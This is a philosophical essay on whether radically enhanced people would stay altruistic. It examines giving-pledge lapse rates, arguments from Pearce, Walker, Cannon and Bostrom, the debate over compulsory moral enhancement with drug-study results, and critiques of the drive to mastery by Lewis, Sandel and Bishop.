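Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income for life, has much larger numbers. Five years after they start, only about 30% of its pledgers are recording donations on its platform. If the rest had all stopped giving, the lapse rate would be 21% a year. But pledgers don't have to report their donations, and a commenter on *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* had kept the pledge for ten years while reporting barely any. The true rate is therefore lower, though it's hard to say by how much. According to Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, pledgers are lapsing faster than the organisation previously estimated, but those who stay give more over time.

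Some of these rates are above 6.5% and others below, so they don't settle whether a typical altruist should wait. They do suggest the answer depends on the person, since the most involved people lapsed least. This counts against Marta's plan, because the people in these samples were mostly giving or volunteering already, often among friends who did the same. Someone who puts off helping for 20 years has no such habit and fewer people around her who would notice if she gave up. I also know of no reason to think these donors became vastly more powerful, so we can't tell from their record whether power, or enhancement itself, would have changed their aims.

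A donor who doubts her future self can put money into a charitable trust and give up the right to take it back. Marta can't commit a better memory this way, but she can start small by giving away a tenth of each year's growth. Her capability then grows by 6.3% a year and still reaches 3.39 units after 20 years, and she gets into the habit of giving.

Stopping ageing makes the problem worse. The break-even doesn't depend on how long Marta waits, so if waiting is right this year, it will be right next year too. An ordinary doctor has to stop waiting eventually because she will die, but an ageless one can wait for a century. At a 5% yearly risk, her expected help after that century is 5.1 units, with a 0.6% chance that she helps anyone. She helps nobody if she never stops waiting, even if she never lapses.

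### When generosity costs almost nothing

The argument from abundance depends less on Marta's character. More thinks that intelligent use of technology and expansion into space can remove limits on resources. If he is right, giving a stranger a good life might one day cost a rich person almost nothing. Even someone who cared a thousand times more about herself than about the stranger would do it, because she wouldn't miss what she gave.

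This is plausible for food, medicine and anything else that people can copy cheaply. It doesn't work for the final say over a decision, which stays scarce however rich everyone gets. It also requires that people eventually have enough, which an omnipotender never does.

Being able to afford generosity doesn't seem to be enough to make people generous. Many millions of people could give away a tenth of their income and remain comfortable, but Giving What We Can has roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers. This is only weak evidence, because plenty of people give in other ways.

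A society can also be very rich while most of its members own very little. Hughes (2002), in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, expects automation to make work increasingly unnecessary and, unless governments act, to worsen inequality. People without work or property might then live on gifts from the owners of the machines. The owners would have enormous power over everyone else because they could stop these gifts, however lavish, at any time. They would also need other people less, which would weaken More's practical reasons for benevolence.

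### Sharing the capability itself

People who have the capabilities themselves don't have to rely on gifts. The Transhumanist Declaration of Baily and colleagues partly supports this goal. It calls for heavy funding of ways to preserve life and health and to relieve grave suffering, and it recognises responsibilities to future generations. But it doesn't guarantee anyone access to enhancement. Its clause on personal choice is about allowing people to enhance themselves, which doesn't help those who can't afford the treatment.

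In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), Bostrom made wide access a basic condition of the transhumanist project, along with global security and technological progress. He thought that, ideally, everyone should have the chance to become posthuman. Some of his reasons are altruistic, such as fairness and the relief of suffering. Others would appeal to an egoist, since wide access wins support for the project and improves one's own chances of benefiting. The egoist's reasons are useful because they don't depend on goodwill, but they are much weaker for a billionaire who has already been enhanced.

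Hughes wants governments to guarantee access to enhancements. In an interview with the IEET, he said that he and others called their position "democratic transhumanism" when he wrote *Citizen Cyborg*, and have since adopted the word "technoprogressive". They believe that democracy requires a fairly equal distribution of wealth and power. Hughes proposes that national health insurance should cover enhancements, so that parents can give their children capacities equal to other children's. He doesn't expect to eliminate differences in intelligence, but he thinks technology could soon guarantee everyone enough to be an active citizen.

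The *Technoprogressive Declaration* (2014), which Hughes drafted with other transhumanists and futurists, calls for far more public research on ageing and universal access to the resulting therapies. It also calls for a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong access to education. IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, which Hughes wrote after the 2024 US election, adds progressive taxation, the break-up of monopolies and experiments with public ownership of the most powerful AI models.

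Libertarians think much of this is unnecessary. Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway* accuses Hughes of grafting old-fashioned social democracy onto transhumanism, and points out how tolerant libertarian transhumanists are of other people's choices. But letting people use a technology doesn't help them pay for it. Libertarians can add that competition often makes new products cheap, though it can't do so if the first owners prevent it.

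People who are enhanced first might well try to keep enhancement from others. Suppose a thousand people get a treatment that greatly improves their thinking ten years before anyone else. They could buy up the patents, fund friendly politicians and persuade regulators that the treatment is too dangerous for general use. Hughes's proposals would make each of these harder. He wants to limit monopolies and overly strict intellectual property law, to fund access publicly, and to have governments that can judge the safety of enhancements without corporate influence. But these safeguards work only if a government adopts them before the thousand are strong enough to block them.

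Hughes himself worries more about the early adopters' safety. He expects unenhanced people to feel threatened by posthumans, and he thinks posthumans will be so outnumbered that they will need a strong democratic state to protect them. That gives early adopters a selfish reason to support democracy for as long as being outnumbered puts them at risk, which depends on how fast capability grows. A ten-year head start makes someone about twice as capable as the people behind her if capability grows 7% a year, and about 58 times as capable if it grows 50% a year. At the faster rate, a majority might no longer be able to make her do anything.

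A state strong enough to restrain her would also have a great deal of power over everyone else. More's principles emphasise this danger, and his demand that the law bind legislators and enforcers equally seems a necessary addition to Hughes's programme. The two men are closer than their politics suggest, since Hughes reports that the prospect of technological catastrophe led More to move away from libertarianism and endorse preventive government policies.

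That prospect also limits how widely power can be shared. A cure for ageing is safe to give to everybody, but if everybody can make a deadly virus, each person has power over everyone's life. Hughes thinks only governments can guard against such dangers, since no insurance policy covers the accidental destruction of the biosphere. Sharing medicine while restricting weapons is reasonable when the two are separate. Great intelligence may be harder to classify as one or the other, because a person clever enough to cure any disease could probably also create one, so it would matter a good deal whether enhancement had also made her kinder.

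## Would enhanced people be kinder, or have to be made so?

Some transhumanists expect that enhancing people's minds would also make them kinder. If they are right, seeking greater capability would strengthen altruism. Others doubt this and propose moral enhancement through drugs, genetic modification or brain stimulation before anyone becomes much more powerful.

### Feeling other creatures' pain

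Bostrom's co-founder David Pearce thinks that IQ tests measure only a narrow ability, the kind people use in mathematics and programming. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, describes a "full-spectrum superintelligence" that could also see the world from any other creature's point of view. He argues, roughly, that it would have to be benevolent:

1. Intelligence includes representing the world accurately.
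2. How a creature's suffering feels to that creature is part of the world.
3. So a complete intelligence would represent that suffering at least as well as the sufferer does.
4. Nobody can wantonly hurt a creature whose pain they feel as their own.
5. So a complete intelligence would not wantonly hurt anyone.

His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which someone who sees another person get cut is likely to feel a stab of pain too. He proposes that people eventually engineer a stronger version of it into themselves.

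Pearce himself raises the objection that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but they don't care. He answers that knowing about pain differs from representing what it is like, and that sociopaths can do only the first. This seems reasonable, since most people are more moved by one hungry child in front of them than by an accurate report of a famine.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks because it applies only to people who act "wantonly". People often accept pain for the sake of a goal, as marathon runners do, and an omnipotender who felt his rivals' pain might accept it in the same way. Jethro Knights, who would kill his wife to reach his goals, isn't wanton either. Feeling her death as his own would make killing her a greater sacrifice, but he already thinks almost any sacrifice is worth making. Someone who can redesign her own brain could also turn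 off her ability to feel others' pain, which would be easier than helping everyone who is suffering.

The argument also depends heavily on how Pearce defines superintelligence. Qualia Computing's *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016) quotes an interview in which he says that a being who doesn't grasp that other subjects are as real as itself is ignorant, and that "by definition a super-intelligence is not ignorant". Anyone may define the word that way, but we still don't know whether the beings who get power will be superintelligent in his sense. Marta could have a better memory and need less sleep without feeling anyone's pain more vividly.

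Readers pressed this point in comments on *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, a 2019 reprint of the argument. G Gordon Worley III objected that humans empathise by reusing the machinery they use to model themselves, and that a superintelligence might model others differently. A defender of Pearce replied that such a mind would not be full-spectrum, but granted that even a completely unfeeling AI could "take over the world", so the argument could show at most that one kind of powerful mind would be kind.

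That mind might not be kind in a way we would like, and Pearce's own account implies that compassion does not make power safe. He doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want humans to go on existing in their present form, given what they do to one another and to animals. It might convert each of us into "a blissful smart angel". He also thinks idealists are more likely to wipe out humanity than misanthropes or unstable dictators are. He has in mind compassionate people who care above all about ending suffering, and who might use a biological weapon to end it along with everyone who suffers.

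### Wiser successors

Mark Walker, a philosopher at New Mexico State University, relies less on what intelligence is and more on how bad the alternatives are. First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?* quotes the thesis of his 2009 essay *Ship of Fools*, that creating posthumans may be very dangerous but "it is even more dangerous not to attempt it". His case runs roughly as follows:

1. More and more people will be able to do enormous harm, especially with biotechnology.
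2. Giving up the knowledge and tools would take draconian measures that nobody is likely to adopt.
3. Posthumans would have little more capacity for evil than humans will soon have anyway.
4. Posthumans could be smarter and more virtuous than humans.
5. So creating them is the best available bet for avoiding extinction.

A critic at The New Atlantis calls this close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that if we make wiser and better beings, they will act more wisely and better. The critic also doubts the third premise, because neuroscience may open up new ways to hurt and degrade people, and some things may be worse than the end of civilisation. That doubt seems right, because someone who can already kill everybody can still become more able to enslave them.

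A bigger gap lies between the fourth premise and the conclusion. Suppose a thousand people can each make a virus that would end civilisation. If we then create a hundred saintly posthumans, the thousand remain as dangerous as before. The posthumans reduce the risk only if they replace the thousand, persuade them, invent a defence or stop them by force. A defence would be ideal, but Walker's argument needs a reason to expect one. Stopping them by force requires great power over others, so that version of the plan depends entirely on the posthumans remaining saintly.

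Walker agrees with the pessimists that posthumans would not become good unless somebody made them so. His entry on transhumanism for the Eugenics Archive lists virtue as a separate target for enhancement, alongside intelligence, longevity and happiness, and mentions the worry that enhancing intelligence alone might produce "evil geniuses". Walker's *Enhancing genetic virtue*, also from 2009, proposes that philosophers, psychologists and geneticists look for the genetic correlates of virtuous behaviour and then enhance them.

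### Must survivors be benevolent?

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, offers an argument that would work even if nobody tried to make posthumans kinder. It forms one part of a larger case for believing that benevolent posthumans created our world. Cannon (2010), in *Trust in Posthumanity and the New God Argument*, lists seven assumptions for the whole case, of which the step about benevolence needs three:

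1. Humanity will not go extinct before becoming posthuman.
2. Posthumans' power to destroy has probably grown faster than their power to defend themselves.
3. If so, then either posthumans are probably more benevolent than we are, or we will probably go extinct before becoming posthuman.

It follows that posthumans are probably more benevolent than we are. Cannon takes the first assumption on trust. For the second, he notes that gunpowder overcame walls and that nobody has found a practical defence against a nuclear explosion. For the third, he observes that people have had terrible weapons for decades and have mostly refrained from using them.

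The third assumption leaves out other ways to survive. Rivals might hold back because they fear retaliation. They might spread out so far that no weapon could reach all of them. Or one power might disarm the rest, and then it would not need to be benevolent to survive, because nobody else could destroy it.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that civilisations approaching posthumanity come in three kinds, with different chances of lasting:

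| Kind of civilisation | Share at the start | Chance of surviving | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals who care about one another | 10% | 90% | 25% |
| Hostile rivals | 60% | 5% | 8% |
| One ruler who has disarmed everyone else | 30% | 80% | 67% |

Cannon is partly right in this example, because caring rivals rise from 10% of the total to 25% of the survivors. But two thirds of the survivors live under a single ruler, who could be kind or cruel. Different numbers would give a different answer. However, Cannon gives no reason to think that single rulers are rare, and an omnipotender would be trying to become one.

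Cannon grants that self-interest "surely" encourages benevolence, which makes the record so far weaker evidence of altruism. If two countries avoid nuclear war because each would be destroyed, they are being prudent, and their restraint would disappear if one of them found a perfect shield. This kind of self-interest also works only between beings who can hurt each other. Nuclear powers have become more careful about fighting each other, while humans kill billions of animals, who can't retaliate. Posthumans might similarly get on well with their equals and treat unenhanced people much as we treat chickens.

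### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that intelligence does not guarantee good aims. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A mind with a great deal of that skill could use it to cure diseases or to make as many paperclips as possible.

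The thesis is compatible with Pearce's argument, because the two men mean different things by intelligence. Pearce himself calls the two concepts orthogonal "pre-reflectively". A better objection to Bostrom is that there may be moral truths, which a clever enough being would discover and then want to act on. Bostrom replies that a being could be superb at prediction and planning and still lack whatever makes moral truths motivating. This seems right, because someone can work out what would help a stranger without wanting to do it.

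But the thesis is only about what is possible. It implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, not that clever beings are usually unkind or that their goals are random. Enhanced people would start with human motives, including a good deal of affection, so a smarter Marta would probably still want to cure people at first.

Tomer Fekete, chief science officer of a company that measures brain activity, reached a similar conclusion about reshaping human minds in *Yes, we can! But should we?* (November 2026). He imagines "neuroscaping", a technology that could steer brain activity precisely enough to produce any experience or capacity someone specified. One user might ask for patience and compassion and use them to help others, while another might ask for immunity to remorse or a taste for domination. "Nothing in neuroscaping as a method favors the saint over the monster", Fekete writes.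 The method optimises whatever target it is given, and no model of the brain, however accurate, can show which target is good.

People who seek power could use neuroscaping to remove feelings that get in their way. A general whose pity slows him down can now only try to ignore it, but he could then have it removed. If ruthlessness helps people win, competition would give others a reason to do the same.

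### The case for moral enhancement

If kindness doesn't come with intelligence, perhaps we should enhance it separately. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that this is urgent. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), a critique by the philosopher John Harris, quotes their main claims, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
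2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people.
3. In a huge population, somebody is bound to want to do so, unless most people have been morally enhanced.
4. So cognitive enhancement makes catastrophe more likely until we have effective moral enhancement.
5. So finding moral enhancements, and using them, is urgent.

The first claim is plausible for individuals. A driver can kill ten people in a few seconds, but very few people ever get the chance to save ten lives that quickly. The claim is less clearly true of humanity as a whole, since the vaccine that eradicated smallpox has saved many millions of lives. The argument works even if science does a very large amount of good, because extinction would end all of it.

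The third claim rests mostly on arithmetic. Suppose a million people know how to make a deadly virus, and each has a one in a million chance of deciding to release it in a given year. The chance that at least one releases it that year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If a treatment made everyone ten times less likely to do it, the chance would fall to 9.5%.

Now suppose the treatment works perfectly but is voluntary, and 90% of people take it. If those who refuse are no more dangerous than anybody else, the yearly chance is again 9.5%. But people who want to kill millions are unlikely to volunteer to lose that desire. If the 10% who refuse account for 80% of the danger, the chance is 55%. That is barely better than doing nothing, so the argument tends towards compulsion.

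In a 2013 debate, published as Harris and Savulescu (2015), *A Debate about Moral Enhancement*, Savulescu said that a moral enhancement treatment should be compulsory if it is "very effective and safe, and uncontroversially good". He compared it to compulsory schooling, which is also meant to instil values. He also thinks the problem is much wider than terrorism. Humans evolved in groups of about 150, he says, and care mostly about people they know, so they are bad at dealing with climate change and global poverty, which mainly affect strangers and people not yet born.

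Fekete would draw the line elsewhere, allowing society to act against threats, preparations for harm and harmful deeds, but not to require anyone to have an approved mental life. He compares exceptional powers of persuasion to physical strength, which isn't assault until someone uses it to attack another person. This is a good rule for most powers, because we can usually restrain people after they do something wrong. It is harder to defend when a single misuse could be catastrophic, especially if the police could easily miss the preparations.

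### Harris's reply

In the debate, Harris shared Savulescu's worries about new weapons and accepted that a safe and effective moral enhancement might reasonably be compulsory. But he reads Persson and Savulescu as wanting to hold back science until moral enhancement is widespread, and he objects because he looks to science for protection. He wants protection from nature too, which he calls "probably the biggest bioterrorist that we face". He gives the example of two laboratories that engineered a strain of bird flu that could spread through the air. Terrorists might copy the strain, but the laboratories made it because the virus might have mutated that way by itself.

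Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that holding back cognitive enhancement would also hold back moral enhancement, because somebody has to invent the moral enhancements and greater cognitive ability would help. Persson and Savulescu's plan to wait for moral enhancement could therefore delay it.

Harris also thinks that moral enhancement must largely be cognitive. The available drugs act on simple feelings, such as sympathy, and he fears that they would make him rush to help someone who falls down in front of him and forget people in greater need whom he can't see. He also wouldn't want to weaken a mother's capacity for rage when somebody attacks her child. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a 2011 reply to Harris, argues that feelings can respond to direct treatment even when thoughts help cause them. It grants that such treatment could make people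 worse, particularly if they have mistaken moral beliefs, but finds no argument that it typically would. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon take a middle position in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), arguing that nobody can aim at one kind of enhancement without partly aiming at the other.

His best-known objection draws on Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He argues that the freedom to fall is part of what makes human life worthwhile, and that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot help doing. Persson and Savulescu had imagined a God Machine, a computer that reads people's decisions and blocks any decision to commit an atrocity. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they reply that the machine would leave people free in nearly everything else, and that protecting victims justifies the restriction.

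That reply seems strong as a defence of preventing murder, since we already lock up murderers. But the machine doesn't make anyone more altruistic. Someone it stops from poisoning a city may hate the inhabitants as much as ever. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017) notes that blocking actions doesn't count as moral enhancement on one common definition, which requires better motives.

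Harris's objection looks weaker when it is applied to changing people's motives. Many people could never bring themselves to torture a child, and we don't think this makes them less free or less good. If a pill gave Jethro the same horror of killing Zoe that most husbands would have, he would still be choosing what to do. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (2017) adds that, on present evidence, such treatments would probably shift some moral decisions and leave others unchanged, so they pose little threat to the freedom to fall. The objection is stronger when someone else decides which motives Jethro should have.

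### Who chooses the morals?

People disagree about right and wrong, so they will disagree about what counts as a moral enhancement. One way round this is to look for a minimum standard that nearly everyone accepts. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (2017) suggests that a treatment qualifies if it makes someone more likely to consider another person's welfare in one situation, without making them less likely to consider that person's welfare in another situation, or anyone else's.

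This test is useful because a treatment can fail it. For example, a drug that makes soldiers devoted to their comrades and crueller to the enemy would fail. But passing it settles rather little, because a treatment could make Marta consider everyone's welfare and leave her no wiser about whether to save five people by sacrificing one.

Whoever settles such questions for everybody would have an extraordinary kind of power over others. By designing people's morals, they could make people want to obey, which goes further than a dictator's power to force obedience. Fekete points out that even a private customer doesn't write her own objective, because engineers have to turn her request into something a machine can measure. A device that is rewarded when she reports less distress might relieve the distress or just make her less inclined to report it. Her later satisfaction wouldn't prove much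 either, since the treatment could have produced that too.

In *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, Andersson (2014) argues that the moral defects that supposedly make enhancement necessary may also stop it from working. If voters and politicians care too little about strangers to prevent climate change, they seem unlikely to pay for a treatment that mainly benefits strangers. Leaders who are too selfish to be trusted with biological weapons are also too selfish to be trusted with everyone's motives. Flawed people have sometimes set up institutions that restrained them, such as independent courts, so the problem isn't hopeless. But a programme that depends on unusually good people to run it is likely to run into trouble early.

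### What the drugs do

All of this would be more pressing if a drug reliably made people more altruistic. Researchers have tested several candidates, usually by giving volunteers a single dose and having them play games for money.

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth and bonding, had the most promising start. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave 58 men either an oxytocin nasal spray or a placebo, then asked them to decide how much money to hand to a stranger, who could return some of it or keep it all. Of the men on oxytocin, 45% handed over the maximum, compared with 21% on placebo. However, giving oxytocin to the strangers did not change how much they returned. The hormone made people more trusting, which is risky among selfish people, but it did not make them more generous.

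Even the effect on trust has not held up well. In 2020, Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 people, using methods they had fixed in advance, and found no overall effect. Other experiments found that oxytocin made Dutch men favour their own group. Pearce mentions several pitfalls of mass treatment, including this tendency and the risk that treated people would be exploited by anyone who hadn't taken oxytocin.

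Citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin levels, gave clearer results. In 2015, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers one dose and offered them money to accept painful electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. The results show what people gave up, on average, to prevent each shock:

| | To spare themselves | To spare a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p |
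| Citalopram | 60p | 73p |

People on citalopram gave up about two thirds more to spare a stranger pain. But they also gave up about 70% more to spare themselves, so the stranger's pain mattered no more to them relative to their own than before. The drug seems to have made them dislike harm in general. In an earlier experiment by Crockett's group, it also made people less willing to endorse killing one person to save several others. Some philosophers would consider that an improvement, but utilitarians would consider it an unwanted side effect.

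MDMA, the drug in ecstasy, is the closest thing to the kindness pill people imagine. Cédric Hysek and colleagues (2014) gave 32 volunteers 125 mg of it in one session and a placebo in another. On MDMA, the volunteers reported stronger feelings for people in photographs, and the men, though not the women, shared more money. The volunteers also got worse at recognising fearful, angry and sad faces, which is a serious drawback in a treatment meant to make people respond to suffering. This runs against Pearce's hope that caring more and understanding more go together. In a later experiment with 20 men, Anthony Gabay and colleagues found that MDMA increased cooperation with trustworthy partners but not with untrustworthy ones, which should reassure anyone who fears that the drug makes people easy to exploit. Both results need some caution because people can usually tell whether they have taken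 MDMA and may behave as they think they should.

Savulescu's example is propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure. His student Sylvia Terbeck gave either propranolol or a placebo to 36 white volunteers and found less unconscious racial bias among those who took the drug, though it didn't change the attitudes they expressed openly.

Researchers have since turned to psychedelics, though philosophers are still working out the arguments. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, published in January 2025, is a plan for reviewing the ethical case for and against using the drugs to improve people morally.

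These experiments involved small sums or brief pain, and they ended within hours of the dose. None gave anyone lasting power over other people, so they can't show whether a drug would protect an enhanced person's goodwill from the effects of power. A pill also has to be taken repeatedly. Marta could start taking one because she cared about her patients and feared losing that concern, but if she lost it anyway, she would have little reason to renew the prescription.

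## The objection that the wish for mastery is itself the fault

Some critics object to radical enhancement because they think the problem begins with the wish to master human nature. They would still object if a pill could keep enhanced people permanently kind. Their case rests partly on predictions about how people would behave, which could turn out to be false, and partly on moral judgements that would hold however generous enhanced people were.

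### Lewis on who has the power

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, made the best-known version of the objection in three lectures in 1943, published as *The Abolition of Man* (2015 e-book). The last lecture begins with a man dying of tuberculosis who boasted that humanity had nature "whacked". Lewis tells the story to show that he doesn't despise the benefits of science, but he asks which people have the power when we say that "man" has power over nature.

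Lewis's examples are the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Buying a ticket doesn't give a passenger the power to fly. The people who own or make aeroplanes can refuse to carry him, and somebody else can use one to bomb him. Contraception gives the living power over people who don't exist yet, and if they use it for selective breeding, one generation decides what the next will be like. Lewis concludes that each new power over nature is "a power over man as well".

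Tuberculosis is a poor example for Lewis. A few months after the lectures, researchers isolated streptomycin, the first antibiotic that worked against the disease. Whoever controlled the supply had power over patients, but a patient who had recovered no longer needed the supplier. Smallpox suits his argument better. After its eradication, countries stopped routine vaccination, so most people now have no immunity and anybody who obtained the virus could threaten them. Even so, hardly anyone wants smallpox back. A capability can create some power over others and still be well worth having, and Lewis says he isn't yet judging whether the result is good or bad.

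He is more worried about future generations. If one generation learns to make its descendants whatever it likes, everyone born later will be weaker, even if they have wonderful machines, because their ancestors will have decided how they use those machines. A small group within that generation would make the decisions, so the conquest of nature ends with the rule of "a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions".

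Bostrom's "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) contains a good reply, though he directs it at a similar argument by the philosopher Hans Jonas. Our descendants will presumably have better technology than we do, so if they dislike the improvements we made to their health or intelligence, they can reverse them.

This works for a better memory or a longer life but not for motives, because people engineered by their ancestors to be obedient might be able to undo the change but never want to. Lewis's argument is therefore much stronger against compulsory moral enhancement than against a cure for ageing. That is awkward for Persson and Savulescu, who want moral enhancement to make other powers safe.

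### What would guide the designers?

Lewis calls the people who design everybody else's conscience the Conditioners. He uses "Tao" for the traditional moral principles that he thinks we all inherit, and that earlier teachers obeyed as well as taught. The Conditioners have put themselves outside the Tao, since they regard it as something to manufacture.

He argues that they would then have no basis for deciding what to manufacture. They know how to produce a dozen different ideas of goodness in people, but they can't use one to judge the rest without begging the question. Duty and concern for the species can't guide them, because they are also deciding whether anyone should go on feeling either. They can only follow whatever desires they happen to have, which depend on heredity, digestion and the weather. So nature, which they thought they had conquered, ends up ruling them and everyone they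 designed.

Lewis allows that the Conditioners might have some benevolent impulses, but he argues that nothing would make them prefer those impulses to others, so they would be kind only by chance. He says his argument is not about power corrupting people, and he doesn't assume that the Conditioners are bad.

The weak step in Lewis's argument is the inference that someone who knows how a value arose will no longer hold it. Marta may know that she cares about her patients because of evolution and an affectionate mother, and still care about them just as much. If she had to choose a child's motives, she would choose kind ones because she wants the child to be kind. Lewis would answer that she is still inside the Tao and so hasn't completed the conquest. That seems right, but it means his conclusion applies only to people who treat all their values as raw material at once. It would not apply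 to Marta if she redesigned her memory but kept her concern for others fixed.

Lewis doubts that anyone in history has rejected traditional morality, gained power and used it benevolently. A defender of this claim could dismiss any counterexample by saying that a benevolent ruler must have kept some traditional morality, so a fair test would have to identify the rulers who had rejected it before looking at how they ruled. Lewis also suspects that the Conditioners would hate the people they had made, out of envy for lives that at least seemed meaningful, though he calls this "a mere conjecture".

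### Sandel on gifts and luck

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, is less concerned with who has the power than with the attitude of the people who want it. In *The Case against Perfection*, an *Atlantic* essay that he later expanded into a book, Sandel (2004) objects to what he calls the "drive to mastery". This drive misses "the gifted character of human powers and achievements", according to a passage quoted on the blog Times and Seasons. A gift, in this sense, is something people have not earned and cannot completely control.

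Sandel thinks a sense of giftedness matters to nonbelievers as well as to believers, who can thank God for their gifts. In the extract that Macmillan reprints, he says that losing this sense would transform "humility, responsibility, and solidarity". Parents learn humility because they can't choose what their child will be like. Responsibility would grow, perhaps unbearably, since people can be blamed for whatever they could have chosen. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short.

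The argument about solidarity matters most for altruism:

1. Successful people owe their talents largely to luck.
2. Knowing this makes them readier to share with people who were less lucky.
3. Enhancement would make talents look like achievements.
4. So enhanced people would be less willing to share.

Sandel compares this to insurance. Suppose a thousand people insure themselves against an illness that costs £100,000 to treat. Each year, 900 of them have a 1% chance of getting it and the other 100 have a 21% chance. If nobody knows who is in which group, everyone pays £3,000 a year. If the 900 learn that their risk is low and set up their own scheme, they pay £1,000 each and the others pay £21,000. People who had enhanced their immune systems would be in the same position as the 900.

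However, the original scheme didn't require altruism, because each member joined out of fear that he might be one of the unlucky ones. Enhancement would remove that selfish reason for helping, and we would then see how many other reasons people had. A country can also require everyone to stay in the scheme, though enhanced voters might abolish it.

An experiment published in 2020 provides evidence for the second step. Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden asked Americans and Norwegians to divide earnings between pairs of workers. Both groups accepted much more inequality when it came from a difference in productivity than when it came from luck.

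The third step is weaker. A girl whose parents bought her a better memory did nothing to earn it. She is as lucky in her parents as any naturally gifted child, and has more people to thank. But people who inherit money sometimes think they deserve it, so Sandel's prediction could come true even if the enhanced were reasoning badly. An experimenter could test it by giving volunteers a drug that improved their performance at a paid task, telling only half of them about the drug's effect, and comparing how much each half shared with the people who did worst.

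### Is medicine mastery too?

The most common reply to Sandel is that medicine is also mastery. A surgeon who cuts out a tumour is not accepting whatever nature sends. In his 2005 paper, Bostrom writes that nature's gifts "are sometimes poisoned" and counts cancer, malaria, dementia and ageing among those we should refuse.

Sandel answers that healing respects our natural capacities by letting them flourish, while enhancement overrides them. This distinction works well enough for a broken leg but less well for vaccines, which give healthy people an immunity they would otherwise lack. If vaccinating a child is compatible with humility, it's hard to see why improving Marta's memory couldn't be.

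The philosopher Frances Kamm makes a more precise objection in "Is There a Problem with Enhancement?" (2005). She distinguishes wanting mastery for its own sake from wanting some good that happens to require it. Parents who want a healthy child would usually be just as pleased if the child were healthy by luck, so they want health and have no particular drive to mastery.

Her distinction suggests asking whether Marta would be just as glad if her patients recovered without her help. If so, Marta wants power only as a means. Jethro Knights would fail a similar test, because he wants omnipotence for more than the safety it brings.

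Kamm also argues that a bad motive doesn't make an act wrong. A scientist who develops a vaccine out of vanity may still be right to develop it. This is a good reason against banning enhancement because of the attitudes of those who want it. But the scientist is still acting from vanity rather than altruism, so the argument leaves open whether the drive to mastery damages people's concern for others.

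The philosopher Allen Buchanan complains in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that Sandel makes psychological claims without supporting evidence. Wanting to improve something is not the same as wanting to control everything. However much people enhanced themselves, they would still get plenty of reminders that a great deal was outside their control, including accidents, other people's choices and whether the people they loved would love them back.

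This is convincing about most enhancements, but the omnipotender wants nothing left outside his control, so Sandel's diagnosis fits him very well. Sandel's book reminded a reviewer in *Commonweal* of the bond trader in Tom Wolfe's *Bonfire of the Vanities* who thinks of himself as a "master of the universe".

Part of Sandel's objection doesn't depend on predictions. He seems to think that failing to appreciate a gift is a fault even if nobody is worse off for it, so evidence that enhanced people were generous wouldn't fully answer him. Bostrom's paper mainly offers a moral reply to critics of this kind, arguing that posthumans could have dignity, both in the sense of deserving full moral respect and in the sense of having a noble character. He points out that a hunter-gatherer might already regard us as posthuman, yet our technology hasn't degraded us. That's a good reason to think great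 capability isn't degrading in itself, but it helps less in deciding whether someone who wants ever more of it has an admirable character.

### Bishop's "ontology of power"

Jeffrey Bishop (2024), a physician and philosopher, argues in *Transhumanism's WEIRD Religion* that the transhumanist movement operates within a "Nietzschean power ontology". He finds the fault in transhumanists' picture of the world, which may influence them whether or not they feel a drive to mastery.

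An ontology is an account of what exists at the most basic level. In an ontology of power, the world consists of forces, and a thing is defined by what it can do and what others can do with it. On this view, a forest is a quantity of timber. A human body is a machine whose output engineers can try to raise, and nothing in the body's nature limits how far they should go.

Bishop adds, following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, that transhumanism has an "ontotheological" structure. Roughly, it explains everything by reference to a highest being, in this case the posthuman. He also ties the movement to the morality and economics of Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic societies, the "WEIRD" of his title.

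If Bishop is right, a transhumanist could sincerely want to help and still misunderstand what help is. Suppose one of Marta's patients has advanced dementia and likes to have his hand held. Holding it won't make him more capable. If she thinks a person's good consists of capability, she will leave him alone and spend the afternoon in the laboratory for the good of humanity.

The charge is fair to some transhumanists. It closely fits Istvan's Three Laws and partly fits More's talk of overflowing power. It doesn't fit Pearce, who cares about suffering and would count the patient's pleasure immediately, or the Transhumanist Declaration, which advocates well-being. Bishop might say that Pearce still regards minds as machinery to adjust, but a surgeon can treat a child's heart as a pump during an operation and still love the child.

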